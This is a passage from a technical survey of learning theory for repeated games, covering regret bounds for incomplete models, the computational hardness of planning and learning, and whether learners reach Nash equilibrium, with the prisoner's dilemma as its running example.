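Z√T is the best possible growth in Z and T, apart from logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require it. The last bound improves on an earlier one that grew like T^(2/3), and assumes that rewards are scaled so that the adversary could always hold an episode's expected total to 1 or less.

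These numbers can still be enormous. The one-in-a-hundred model of Bob needs 101 states. With episodes of 100 rounds, two actions and all hidden factors set to 1, the last bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 per episode only after about two trillion episodes. This is an upper limit for a learner that considers every model with 101 states, and a learner with a short list of models could do much better. Neither paper's algorithm is computationally efficient, although Kosoy and Pathak later found a special case that a learner can handle in polynomial time.

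### How much the guarantees are worth

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay that predates these papers, argues that the provable guarantees are weak because they only require an agent to get the value of a true model. An agent that gets lucky in a way its models don't explain can fail to take advantage of that luck and still meet the guarantees.

In the essay's main example, Alice gets 1 on days with good weather and 0 on other days, and she loses 0.1 whenever she touches a hot stove. Her models set limits on the probability of good weather, and these limits are the same every day. Under her foolish policy, she touches the stove every day if the weather has alternated perfectly between bad and good since the start, and otherwise leaves it alone.

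This policy has low regret under every model. Under a model that guarantees at least a 30 percent chance of good weather each day, perfect alternation soon becomes extremely unlikely. If a model guarantees nothing, its value is 0, and Alice earns 0.4 a day even while burning her hand. When the weather does alternate, only models that guarantee nothing are true, so she can burn her hand every day without violating the low-regret guarantee.

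Richer models reduce the problem. In another of the essay's examples, the weather is good only on days divisible by a square greater than 1, such as 4, 8, 9 and 12. No model with finitely many states describes this pattern completely, but a simple one can guarantee good weather on every fourth and every ninth day. Those are a third of all days, while the true share of good days is about 39 percent. If Alice touched the stove every day, she would average about 0.29, which is less than the model's value of 0.33, so she cannot do this and have low regret. This works because the good days the model leaves out add less to her average than touching the stove takes away.

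In the comments on the essay, Kosoy replied that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only to test a plausible hypothesis under which touching it is beneficial. This defends particular algorithms well, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee. Kosoy proposed a stricter requirement and then withdrew it, because two models can both be true while no single policy is optimal for both.

The later bounds answer part of the criticism. The essay showed only that average regret goes to zero in the limit, while the results of Kosoy and of Appel and Kosoy bound how much the agent loses over a finite time. The market's forecasts also remain accurate when the list of models is very long, which makes it easier to include models that explain most of the agent's luck. But the benchmark is the same, so the stove example still applies. The bounds also don't determine which models an agent smaller than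 its environment should include.

According to the essay, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of irreversible mistakes, or traps. Suppose that under one model, Bob cooperates forever if Alice cooperates in the first round and defects forever if she defects. Under another model, he defects forever if she cooperates in the first round and cooperates forever if she defects. Either first move is disastrous under one of the models, and tossing a coin only halves the expected loss, so no learner can have low regret under both.

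The later bounds avoid traps by assuming that the models' constraints reset each round or episode. Kosoy also proved a limiting result without resets, but it requires that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. Alice's one-in-a-hundred model doesn't meet this condition, since it stops constraining Bob as soon as she defects. If she defects once to test another model, she may permanently lose the 1.98 a round she could have secured. The later bounds apply to her only if Bob forgives her at the start of each episode.

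## When can incomplete models be learned and used in reasonable computing time?

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak described a class of incomplete models that an agent can both learn and act on in polynomial time. They also showed that, for several small extensions of the class, an agent can't do both in polynomial time unless P = NP. The class consists of certain robust bandits, which are learning problems where an adversary can pick any outcome that the true model allows. It doesn't include models of how an opponent reacts to earlier rounds.

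An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem of size n = 100, n³ steps is a million, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰. If P = NP, computers can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP.

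### Three costs

An agent has to write down a model, learn that it is true, and plan with it, and any of these can be hard while the others are easy. Take Alice's model that Bob defects at most once in any hundred rounds as long as she has always cooperated. She can write it down using 101 states. To plan for an episode of 100 rounds, she works backwards from the last round. For each state and each number of rounds left, she compares her two actions, assuming Bob makes the worst move for her that is possible under the model. This takes at most 100 × 101 × 4 = 40,400 payoff calculations, which a computer does in an instant. Learning is the hard part if she starts with every model of this size as a candidate, since the best bound in the previous section allows for trillions of episodes.

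### Planning against a known automaton

The oldest results on planning concern complete models. *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (Gilboa, 1988) studies a player who knows the opponents' finite automata and wants a best response. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its state determines its next move, and the opponents' moves then determine its next state. Tit for tat, for example, needs two states. A best response can be computed in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but the problem is difficult otherwise.

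The reason is the number of states Alice has to plan for. Against one automaton with n states, she only has to track which state it is in, so she is looking for the best path through a graph with n nodes. Against several automata, the graph needs a node for every combination of their states. Ten opponents with ten states each have ten billion combinations, although they have only a hundred states in total.

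Uncertainty about a single opponent has a similar effect. In Ben-Porath (1990), *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, Alice has a probability distribution over the automata that Bob might use. Finding a best response is then difficult in general, and so is checking whether a given automaton is one. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time if the number of candidates is fixed in advance, for example because Bob can only use automata of a certain size. The general difficulty is serious for a Bayesian agent, which has to plan against its whole mixture of hypotheses at once. Kosoy's algorithm for robust bandits avoids this particular difficulty because it plans for one incomplete model at a time.

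Limiting Alice's own memory makes her planning harder. Papadimitriou (1992), in *On players with a bounded number of states*, showed that designing her best automaton becomes harder as the limit on its states becomes tighter. When she has too few states to track Bob exactly, she has to work out which differences between his states she can ignore.

Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, point out a further problem for agents of equal computing power. Every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton, but possibly no automaton can find it. A general-purpose computer can always find it, so finding a best response may require a more powerful kind of machine than either player.

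### Short models that are hard to plan with

Suppose Bob uses multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm. He keeps a score for each of his actions, equal to the total payoff it would have earned so far, and plays each action with probability proportional to e^(η × score), where η is his learning rate. This rule is a complete model of Bob, but *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that planning with it is NP-hard, even if Alice knows every payoff. Unless P = NP, there is some constant c > 0 for which no polynomial-time algorithm can always find moves that earn Alice within cT of the best possible total over T rounds. She may therefore fall short of that total by a fixed average amount per round, however long the game lasts.

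Each of Alice's moves earns her a payoff now and shifts Bob's scores for the rest of the game. Assos and colleagues used this to build games in which finding good play amounts to solving a version of the travelling salesman problem. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to a broad class of learners that seldom play an action whose score has fallen far behind, and to an Alice who may randomize. In the paper's games, Alice first teaches Bob to play certain actions and then profits from them. Some actions can't be taught together without triggering other responses from Bob that limit her profit, so she has to find a large compatible set, which is NP-hard.

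These results concern games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds. Assos and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm for planning against multiplicative weights when each player has only two actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and another for planning against learners with a small memory. Planning is also easy in zero-sum games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that Alice's total winnings can't exceed her maximin payoff times the number of rounds, plus Bob's total regret measured against his best single action in hindsight. So if she knows only that this regret is low, she can come close to the optimum by playing her maximin strategy. In zero-sum games, this incomplete model is almost as useful to her as the full formula, and much easier to use.

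Other opponents are harder still. According to *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines*, computing a best response to a program with limited memory is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe a polynomial-time strategy for Bob in the prisoner's dilemma. A best response to it exists, but no program can find even a near-best one. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, determine which games have computable strategies with no computable best response, when players care about their long-run average payoff. Such strategies exist whenever Bob has an action that keeps Alice below her highest payoff in the game, whatever she does. Rock–paper–scissors has no such strategies, because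 Alice could win against any move she foresaw.

In a simplified version of the construction, Bob sets aside some rounds, further and further apart, for questions. In the nth of these, he treats Alice's move as a guess about whether program number n, run on its own number, outputs 0 or something else. He also runs all these programs a little longer each round. He cooperates until he finds that one of her guesses was wrong, and then defects forever. Guesses about programs that never finish don't matter. A list of right guesses exists, and with it Alice could earn 3 in almost every round by defecting between questions. But no program can produce such a list, so any program that plays for her eventually guesses wrong, and earns at most 1 a round once Bob finds out. An incomplete model can't help her, because no program can secure more than this against him in the long run.

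### Models that take too long to find

Fortnow and Whang also give an example of a model that is easy to state and plan with, but not easy to learn. Bob defects until Alice has played a secret sequence of moves. He then cooperates for as long as she defects. If she cooperates, he goes back to defecting until she plays the sequence again. If Alice knew the sequence, she would play it once and then always defect, earning 3 a round. Until she finds it, she earns at most 1 a round.

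A lock with n states has a sequence of n − 1 moves. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some lock of this size stays closed for the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, or about 10³⁰ rounds with 101 states. Her one-in-a-hundred model needs as many states, but she can tell that model's state from Bob's recent moves. Appel and Kosoy's bound for models with states assumes that the learner sees the current state. A locked Bob defects in every state until the sequence is complete, so Alice can't tell the state from his moves. She therefore can't learn quickly if her candidates include every possible lock.

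Matching pennies has no such locks. Alice could win whichever side Bob shows, so he has no way to reward or punish her earlier moves. Each loss also shows her that her prediction was wrong. Fortnow and Whang describe a polynomial-time strategy that learns to beat any deterministic automaton in this game within a polynomial number of rounds.

### Why polynomial time is not enough

A learner can meet a polynomial-time requirement simply by waiting. Suppose Alice's planning problem takes 2⁶⁰ steps, and she plays arbitrarily for the first 2⁶⁰ rounds. The record of play, which is part of her input, then has 2⁶⁰ entries, so a calculation of 2⁶⁰ steps is polynomial in the size of her input. Her average regret still goes to zero, because a finite stretch of bad play doesn't affect her long-run average. But at a billion rounds per second, she would wait about 36 years.

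Kosoy and Pathak call this Pitt's delaying trick, and Fortnow and Whang used it for repeated games. It turns almost any slow learner into a polynomial-time one without making it useful. To exclude it, Kosoy and Pathak also require the regret to be at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed α > 0. If Alice idles for 2ⁿ rounds, her regret by then can be about 2ⁿ. With α = 1/2, the limit at that point is only 2^(n/2) times a polynomial in n, so the trick fails for large n.

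### A learner that meets both conditions

In Kosoy and Pathak's main setting, the arm x and the outcome y are points in two separate balls, each of any dimension. The reward is the linear function a·x + b·y. Each model is a set of linear equations Cy + Bx + d = 0 that the average outcome must satisfy, and the adversary may choose anything that satisfies them. As in Kosoy's earlier work, the solutions must not meet the edge of the outcome ball at too shallow an angle.

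For example, let the arm be a number x between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be a pair (u, v) in a disc of radius 1. Suppose the true model requires only that u is x/2 on average, and the reward is 2u + v. The adversary can make v as low as −√(1 − x²/4). Alice should therefore play x = 1, which guarantees her an average reward of 1 − √(3/4), or about 0.13. She has to learn the equation u = x/2 to find this out, but she doesn't have to predict v.

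Kosoy and Pathak's simpler learner plays in blocks of n rounds and keeps the same arm throughout each block. It treats an arm and its average outcome as a single vector, (1, x, y). In the example, this is (1, x, u, v), and the true equation confines these vectors to a three-dimensional subspace of a four-dimensional space. Without noise, three blocks in independent directions would reveal the whole subspace. With noise, an average is slightly off, so the learner keeps an ellipsoid instead. The ellipsoid is long in the directions it has seen so far and thin, at first about 1/√n, in the others. In each block, the learner does the following:

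1. It counts an outcome y as possible for arm x if the vector (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid.
2. If some arm has no possible outcome, it plays that arm. Otherwise, it plays the arm with the best worst-case reward over the possible outcomes.
3. It averages the outcomes of the block. If the resulting vector lies outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

This choice of arm is optimistic, as in Kosoy's earlier algorithm. The ellipsoid mostly covers what the adversary has already done, so if the true model also allows worse outcomes, the learner may overlook them until the adversary chooses one.

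In a block of n rounds whose average falls inside the ellipsoid, the learner gets at least the value of the true model, less an error of about 1/√n per round. Over T rounds, these blocks add up to about T/√n to the regret. A block that stretches the ellipsoid can add as much as n, but the number of such blocks grows only with the logarithm of n. With n = T^(2/3), both totals, and therefore the regret, are about T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. In the example, a billion rounds make a thousand blocks of a million rounds each, and at most 176 of the blocks can stretch the ellipsoid.

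The hard step to compute is the second, finding the maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use a standard technique called duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum, leaving a single maximization. This problem isn't convex, which often makes such problems intractable, but it has only nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. A 2016 algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves problems with a fixed number of such constraints to any desired precision in polynomial time.

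### From T^(2/3) to √T

The simpler learner wastes time because it finishes every block, even when the first few outcomes already show that its guess was wrong. The improved learner can stop early. It also considers every outcome in the ball, including those outside the ellipsoid, and gives each arm the score

min over y of [ r(x, y) + λ·p(x, y) ],

where r is the reward and λ is about √T. The penalty p measures how far the vector (1, x, y) reaches beyond what the learner has seen. It is 1 on the surface of the ellipsoid and 4 at twice that distance from the centre. A bad outcome outside the ellipsoid therefore still lowers the score of an arm, unless it is too far out.

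The learner plays the arm with the highest score and updates the average outcome after every round. It ends the block as soon as the number of rounds times the penalty of the average reaches 1. A block therefore lasts two rounds if the penalty stays at 0.5 and a thousand if it stays at 0.001.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the loss over a block of n rounds is at most λ·n·p + n/λ. The stopping rule keeps n·p at 4 or less, so the first term is at most 4λ for any block length. The number of blocks grows with the logarithm of T, so the total loss is about λ + T/λ, and setting λ to √T makes this about √T. For a billion rounds, √T is about 32,000, compared with a million for T^(2/3). The hidden factors are polynomial in the number of dimensions and in the sharpness of the angle condition, and they can still be large. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to the AI model GPT-6 Astra,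 which found it after they gave it their notes.

### Small changes that make the problem hard

A learner that works quickly for every model in a class can also be used to plan for any one of them. The planner runs the learner in a simulation where the adversary always picks a nearly worst outcome, then randomly chooses one of the arms the learner played. If the learner's regret is low, most of those arms are nearly optimal. So wherever planning is NP-hard, no deterministic learner can meet Kosoy and Pathak's two conditions unless P = NP. A randomized learner that met them would imply that every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm, which is also unlikely.

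| Setting | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Arms and outcomes in balls, linear equations | easy | easy |
| Arms in a simplex instead | easy | easy |
| Outcomes in a simplex instead | hard | hard |
| Arms in a general polytope instead | hard | hard |
| Coefficients of the outcome depend on the arm | hard | hard |
| Hidden group (described below) | easy | hard |

A polytope is a shape with flat faces and corners, and a simplex is the simplest kind, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. If the arms form a simplex in n dimensions, the learner only needs to consider its n + 1 corners. A cube in n dimensions has only 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners, and in Kosoy and Pathak's construction one of the corners is the best arm. Choosing among them is as hard as MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. MAX-CUT also appears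 when the outcomes form a simplex, because the worst-case reward can then be a sum of absolute values, and the best choice of signs divides the points into two groups.

The fifth row covers trilinear constraints, which are linear separately in the arm, the outcome and the model's unknown parameters. In the hard cases that Kosoy and Pathak built, each arm has exactly one possible average outcome, which is the same under every model. The learner has nothing to learn and the adversary has no real choice, so the only difficulty is planning. Kosoy's earlier framework allows these constraints, and its regret bound of about √T still holds for a learner with unlimited computing time.

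In the last row, each model specifies a hidden group of k people, out of n, who are all friends with one another. Every round, Alice names k people. She then sees a complete list of friendships, and her reward is the share of pairs in her group who are friends. The adversary may choose any friendships outside the hidden group. If Alice knew the group, she would name it and earn 1. If the adversary shows the same list every round, she has to find k people on it who are all friends to keep her regret low, which is the NP-hard problem CLIQUE. Unlike in the lock example, she has all the information she needs after one round, but she can't process it quickly. With 100 people and groups of 20, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups to consider. A perfect planner for known models wouldn't help, and Kosoy and Pathak leave open what would.

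### The distance to a repeated game

A model in a robust bandit has to place the same constraints on the adversary in every round, so it can't represent "Bob cooperates if Alice cooperated last time". Such models are enough for some games. Kosoy treats a repeated zero-sum game with unknown payoffs as a robust bandit in which each model is a possible payoff table. Alice only wants to secure the maximin payoff of the true table, so she doesn't need to know how Bob reacts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same approach gives her a payoff of 1 per round, because any higher payoff depends on how Bob reacts.

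Even games without memory don't fit the efficient setting exactly. Each round of a finite game ends in one of a fixed list of joint actions, so the average outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. This matters little in a game as small as the prisoner's dilemma, which has four joint actions, because the hardness results apply to families of problems of growing size.

Alice could take reactions into account by treating a policy for a whole episode as a single arm, but the number of arms would be enormous. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a policy that responds to Bob's moves has to specify an action in 1,023 situations, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ deterministic policies. Models with states describe reactions much more compactly. Appel and Kosoy's regret bound covers such models if the learner can see the state and each episode starts afresh, but Appel and Kosoy did not address computing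 time. Kosoy and Pathak suggest trying to extend their techniques to that setting.

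## What must an incomplete model say for an agent to gain from it in a game?

An agent gains from an incomplete model in a game if the model is true, learnable, and has a value higher than her maximin payoff. For her play to be a best response, the model must also bound what she could have earned by playing differently. Existing theorems cover the gain in payoff fairly well, but for most repeated games no one has yet shown how to get from there to Nash equilibrium.

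### The payoff floor

A model of Bob is true if his moves stay within its limits whatever Alice does, including while she is still learning. Suppose one of Alice's models is true and has value V. By the definition of value, some policy earns at least V a round against every Bob the model allows, including the real one. If Alice's learning algorithm has regret R after T rounds, measured against V, her average payoff is V − R/T. Under regret bounds like those of Appel and Kosoy, R grows more slowly than T, so in the long run she averages at least V.

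*infra bayesian haggling* contains a version of this result for repeated games with discounting. Its models have finitely many states, and each state determines which moves Bob might make, without assigning them probabilities. Alice has a finite list of such models and always follows the most promising one that is consistent with Bob's moves so far. In the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, her payoff is at least the value of any true model on the list.

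The argument is the same as for Kosoy's robust bandit algorithm. Alice follows a model under which her guaranteed payoff is at least as high as under any true model, and either she gets that payoff or Bob's moves refute the model. She can be wrong at most once per model on her list, and a fixed number of mistakes barely lowers a patient player's payoff. The argument requires that her tests do no lasting harm, so she must be able to return to a model's starting state from any of its states.

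A further result covers the infinite set of all models of this kind. Alice adds models to her list in a fixed order as she becomes more patient. The list reaches k models only when γ is so close to 1 that she loses at most 1/k per round by learning with k models.

The guaranteed payoff depends on the model. The empty model, which lets Bob do anything, guarantees Alice only her maximin payoff, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Even with this weak guarantee, the folk theorems imply that two patient learners who both stay above 1 end up with payoffs that some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game would give them, though they might not be playing that equilibrium. Kosoy did not find this result very interesting, because the players only have to learn the rules of the game and nothing about each other.

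### One condition in the prisoner's dilemma

Alice can do much better with the model "if Alice cooperated last round, Bob cooperates now". It leaves open what Bob does in the first round and after she defects. These are her payoffs in the worst case it allows:

| | Alice cooperates now | Alice defects now |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperated last round** | 2 | 3 |
| **She defected last round** | 0 | 1 |

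If she always cooperates, she gets 2 in every round except perhaps the first. If she alternates, she gets 3 and 0, an average of 1.5. If she always defects, she averages 1. A single defection gains her one point now but loses her two in the next round, when she has to cooperate while Bob may be defecting. For a patient player, the value of the model is 2. With discounting, the value falls to 2γ because Bob may defect in the first round. This holds as long as γ is at least 1/2. For γ = 0.9, the value is 1.8.

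Many different Bobs satisfy the model, including one who plays tit for tat, one who always cooperates, and one who uses an enormous calculation to decide how to respond to a defection. A Bob who plays grim trigger does not satisfy it, because he keeps defecting after Alice has returned to cooperation. The model is also easier to learn than the one-in-a-hundred rule, which stops constraining Bob forever once Alice defects. Under this model, one round of cooperation restores the constraint, so Alice can test other models and return to this one.

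Now suppose Bob has the corresponding model of Alice, "if Bob cooperated last round, Alice cooperates now". Both players cooperate from the first round on, because that is the best policy under their models. Both earn 2 a round, and neither ever sees a move that contradicts their model. Neither has to simulate the other or know the other's payoffs.

This need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Bob would keep cooperating whatever Alice did. Alice's model is true and she gets its full value, but she could earn 3 a round by always defecting. She doesn't, because her model also allows for Bob playing tit for tat, in which case always defecting would earn her only about 1 a round.

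Whether the two are in equilibrium depends on what they would do if their models failed. Suppose Bob's only other model is the empty one. If Alice defected right after a round in which he had cooperated, he would drop his first model and defect forever. The most she could gain by deviating is then one extra point in the first round, for which his model makes no prediction. If Bob can expect the same of Alice, two patient players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium with a tiny ε. Alice's model of Bob is then false, because cooperating again after such a defection would not restore his cooperation, but she never defects and so never finds this out.

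### A ceiling as well as a floor

To be sure that Alice's play is close to a best response, we need an upper limit on what she could have earned. The ceiling of a model is the most that any policy could earn against any Bob who satisfies it. If Alice earns at least the value V and the ceiling is U, she can gain at most U − V by changing her strategy. If this gap is at most ε for both players, and both models are true, the players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium.

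The one-condition model has a value of 2 and a ceiling of 3, so the gap is 1. A true claim about what Bob does after a defection can close it. Suppose he then cooperates with probability q. Constant defection earns Alice 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q a round, and alternating earns her 1.5 + q. Both are equal to 2 when q is 1/2, so if q is no higher than that, she can't do better than cooperate. The table shows the long-run figures for a patient Alice:

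| Claim about Bob's move after Alice defects | Value | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| he cooperates with probability at most 0.6 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| he cooperates with probability at most 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| he always defects | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| he always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The model in the third row is still far from a simulation of Bob. It allows him any rule for responding to defections, however complicated, as long as he never forgives with a probability above one half. The claim doesn't raise Alice's guaranteed payoff, but it shows that she isn't missing out on a higher one. In the last row, the claim changes what she does, because she now knows she can defect without being punished.

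Alice has to defect now and then to learn any of these claims. When she defects once and then returns to cooperation, she loses a single point if Bob plays tit for tat, but she loses a point in nearly every later round if he is the learner with the empty model as his fallback.

### Models that only promise a payoff

In 2017 Kosoy suggested getting something like a Nash equilibrium by using models of the form "if you follow this policy, you will get at least r". Such a model doesn't specify the other player's individual moves or what would happen under a different policy.

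Suppose Alice's list contains many policies, each combined with the promises r = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 3. For every policy on the list, one of the true promises is within 0.1 of what that policy would earn. If she has low regret against all the true models, she does as well as the best policy on her list, to within about 0.1. Spacing the promises more closely makes this margin smaller.

But the list may not include the best policy. Against the Bob who defects in every hundredth round, Alice gains a little by defecting in the round before. She needs to count to a hundred to do this, so a list limited to policies with only a few states won't include it. Kosoy acknowledged that the result is not really a Nash equilibrium, since each agent's response is better than a set of simple responses but not the best possible. She thought that for games that are simple in some sense, it should be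 possible to prove that the agents' moves are a pseudorandom sample from a true Nash equilibrium.

This is a milder form of the problem that Nachbar found for complete models. In both cases, the best response may be more complex than anything the agent considers. A Bayesian agent may then make bad forecasts forever, and she is guaranteed only the lowest payoff in the game. An agent with payoff promises loses only the difference between the best response and the best policy on her list.

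A model needs only promises for the payoff floor to hold. Appel and Kosoy used this fact to prove their regret bound for models with states. The set of all such models was too large for their forecasting method, so they replaced each model with a simpler surrogate. The surrogate has one recommended action in each state, with a promise that if Alice takes it, her reward in this step plus a fixed score for the next state will average at least a certain number. After any other action, anything may happen. If the original model is true, so is its surrogate, and a learner with low regret against the surrogate also has low regret against the original.

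The surrogate keeps the lower bound on the agent's payoff but drops the upper bound. If a model allows anything to happen after a deviation, the agent can't use it to conclude that deviating would be a mistake. To approach a best response, an agent that relies on promises needs them for enough policies, whereas a claim about how Bob punishes defection can rule out many policies at once.

### Agents built entirely on promises

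Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, developed a theory of rational choice in which every hypothesis is a promise. In each round, a hypothesis recommends one of the available options and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also chooses an option and estimates its reward. It is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two conditions:

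- In the long run, its estimates are not higher than its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations, and in these tests the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent can take a known amount x or bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. A perfect Bayesian would calculate the digit, which may take far too long. If no method that a bounded inductive agent can run predicts these digits better than chance, the agent learns to bet when x is below 1/2 and to take x when it is above 1/2.

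The conditions lead to a lower bound on payoff in much the same way as a true incomplete model does. Suppose one option always gives a reward of at least L, and a fast program can identify it. The hypothesis "take this option and get at least L" always holds, so the agent can't justify rejecting it forever. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least L, and because they aren't too high on average, its average reward must eventually be at least L too.

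Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another test.

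The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If they had equal time, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, which violates the second condition. Two equally powerful agents are therefore too complex to appear among each other's hypotheses, as in the Bayesian case. This isn't a problem here, because Alice's hypotheses are advice about her own choices and don't have to describe Bob.

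The exact result for games concerns two such agents who repeatedly play the same one-round game. It uses each player's pure maximin payoff, the most that player can guarantee with a single fixed action.

- In the long run, each player averages at least their pure maximin payoff, provided that their hypotheses include at least the very simplest ones.
- Take any probability distribution over joint actions that gives both players more than this. Whatever hypotheses the players must consider, there are two bounded inductive agents whose joint actions settle at frequencies as close to that distribution as one likes.

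In the prisoner's dilemma, two of these agents can therefore end up cooperating almost all the time, although each cares only about the current round. In the proof, they follow a shared schedule. In most rounds, the players carry out the planned distribution. In a small share of rounds, one of them tests rival hypotheses while the other plays the move that is worst for the tester. Alice tests "defect and get 3" only when Bob is defecting too, so she gets 1 every time and has good grounds to reject the hypothesis.

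The result shows that these agents can cooperate, but not that they are likely to, and it also allows much worse outcomes. In matching pennies, the pure maximin payoff is −1, the lowest payoff in the game, so guaranteeing at least that much rules nothing out. Alice could win nine rounds in ten forever, even though Bob could break even by tossing a coin. Oesterheld and colleagues also stress that their theorem is unrelated to the folk theorems for repeated games, because their agents ignore how the current move affects later rounds. They left open whether the frequencies of play converge to mixed Nash equilibria or correlated equilibria. Since the theorem allows agents that settle on neither, proving convergence would require further conditions on the agents.

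### Playing against a population

The gap between floor and ceiling is easier to close if Alice never meets the same opponent twice. Kosoy has proposed studying learners in "population games", where each role has a large population of players who are randomly regrouped every round. Alice then needs only a model of the average opponent, such as "an opponent cooperates with probability 0.3", because she doesn't have to consider how today's opponent will respond tomorrow.

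In the mortal version, each player dies with probability 1 − γ after every round, and a newborn without memories replaces it. Players add up their rewards without discounting, but the risk of death makes them value the future as discounting would. With γ = 0.99, a player lives for 100 rounds on average, and about 10 percent of the population have played fewer than ten rounds. With γ = 0.999, that share falls to about 1 percent.

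The state of such a population is the share of players who have had each possible personal history. Given everyone's learning rule, the state in one round determines the state in the next, and a small change in the first causes only a small change in the second. By a fixed-point theorem, at least one state, called a fixed point, reproduces itself exactly. In that state, each player faces a series of independent opponents drawn from the same distribution. If the learning rule finds a best response to any such series given enough time, the fixed points approach Nash equilibria of the one-round game as γ approaches 1, because nearly all players have then had enough time.

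This requires very little of the learners. They can simply assume that the next opponent will play like a randomly chosen past one. They can also be Bayesian agents, or agents with incomplete models, as long as their hypotheses include every series of independent draws. In matching pennies, no single player has to randomize, which avoids the exact indifference that caused trouble in Foster and Young's theorem. If the Bobs show heads about half the time, some Alices will have seen more heads and others more tails, so the population as a whole is unpredictable.

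Economists had studied a similar system much earlier. *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) analyses Bayesian learners with finite lives who are randomly matched to play a game with several moves. Players see what happens in their own matches but not what their opponents would have done in situations that didn't arise. If lifetimes are long and the players are very patient, the actions in a steady state approximate those of a Nash equilibrium. The survey *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009) explains why the number of moves matters. If players see their opponents' complete strategies after each round, every steady state corresponds to an equilibrium, even under fairly simple learning rules, but otherwise a population can settle into a state that is not a Nash equilibrium.

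Getting this guarantee means losing reciprocity. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium of the population game is for everyone to defect. Players using tit for tat can't punish a constant defector, because the defector meets a new opponent every round who doesn't know about the earlier defections. For the same reason, Alice can no longer expect the model "if I cooperated last round, the other cooperates now" to be true. Everyone gets 1, while two fixed partners could have had 2 each. Kosoy noted that letting players see their opponents' histories makes the game much like an ordinary repeated game again.

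Populations also might never reach the fixed points. Kosoy argued that they converge in two-player zero-sum games, where each player can easily learn to secure the maximin payoff. For other games, she left open whether populations move towards a fixed point from most starting states, and whether every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a fixed point.

### The 2016 programme

Kosoy's list of 2016 began with regret and ended with efficient algorithms, with the results about games in between. In 2017 she added a preliminary step, to find out which classes of models allow low regret at all. The table compares these goals with the theorems that exist:

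| Goal | Proved so far |
|---|---|
| Find out which classes of models are learnable (2017) | Appel and Kosoy found conditions for regret that grows like a power of T below 1 |
| Bound the agent's loss compared with a best response to the true environment (2016) | Bounds exist for the loss compared with the value of a true model |
| Show that strategies survive the repeated removal of dominated ones (2016) | No general theorem |
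| Show convergence to Nash equilibrium under further assumptions about the game (2016) | Fixed points of population games, as γ approaches 1 |
| Find agents of bounded complexity (2016) | Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for one class of linear models, without reactions to earlier rounds |

The result in the second row also uses a different benchmark. In 2016 the aim was to compare the agent with the best response to whatever Bob really does, and to keep its loss no greater than the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve under the model. An agent that met this standard would have a reason to find out whether Bob punishes defection. The later benchmark is the value of the model, which Alice already meets by always cooperating and getting 2.

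In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak still described the grain of truth problem as open. They define it as the search for a general and natural class of strategies that contains a successful learner for that same class. Incomplete models weaken the requirement, because Alice's learning algorithm doesn't have to be among Bob's hypotheses. It only has to satisfy one that has a high value and a small gap.

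Kosoy's 2017 plan was to arrange for each agent to satisfy enough of the other's models for play to converge. The one-condition example shows why this is hard. Alice's model of Bob is true if he cooperates unconditionally, but then she could exploit him. He can prevent this by dropping his own model when she defects, but that makes her model false.

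## Are forecasts that are right on average enough for equilibrium?

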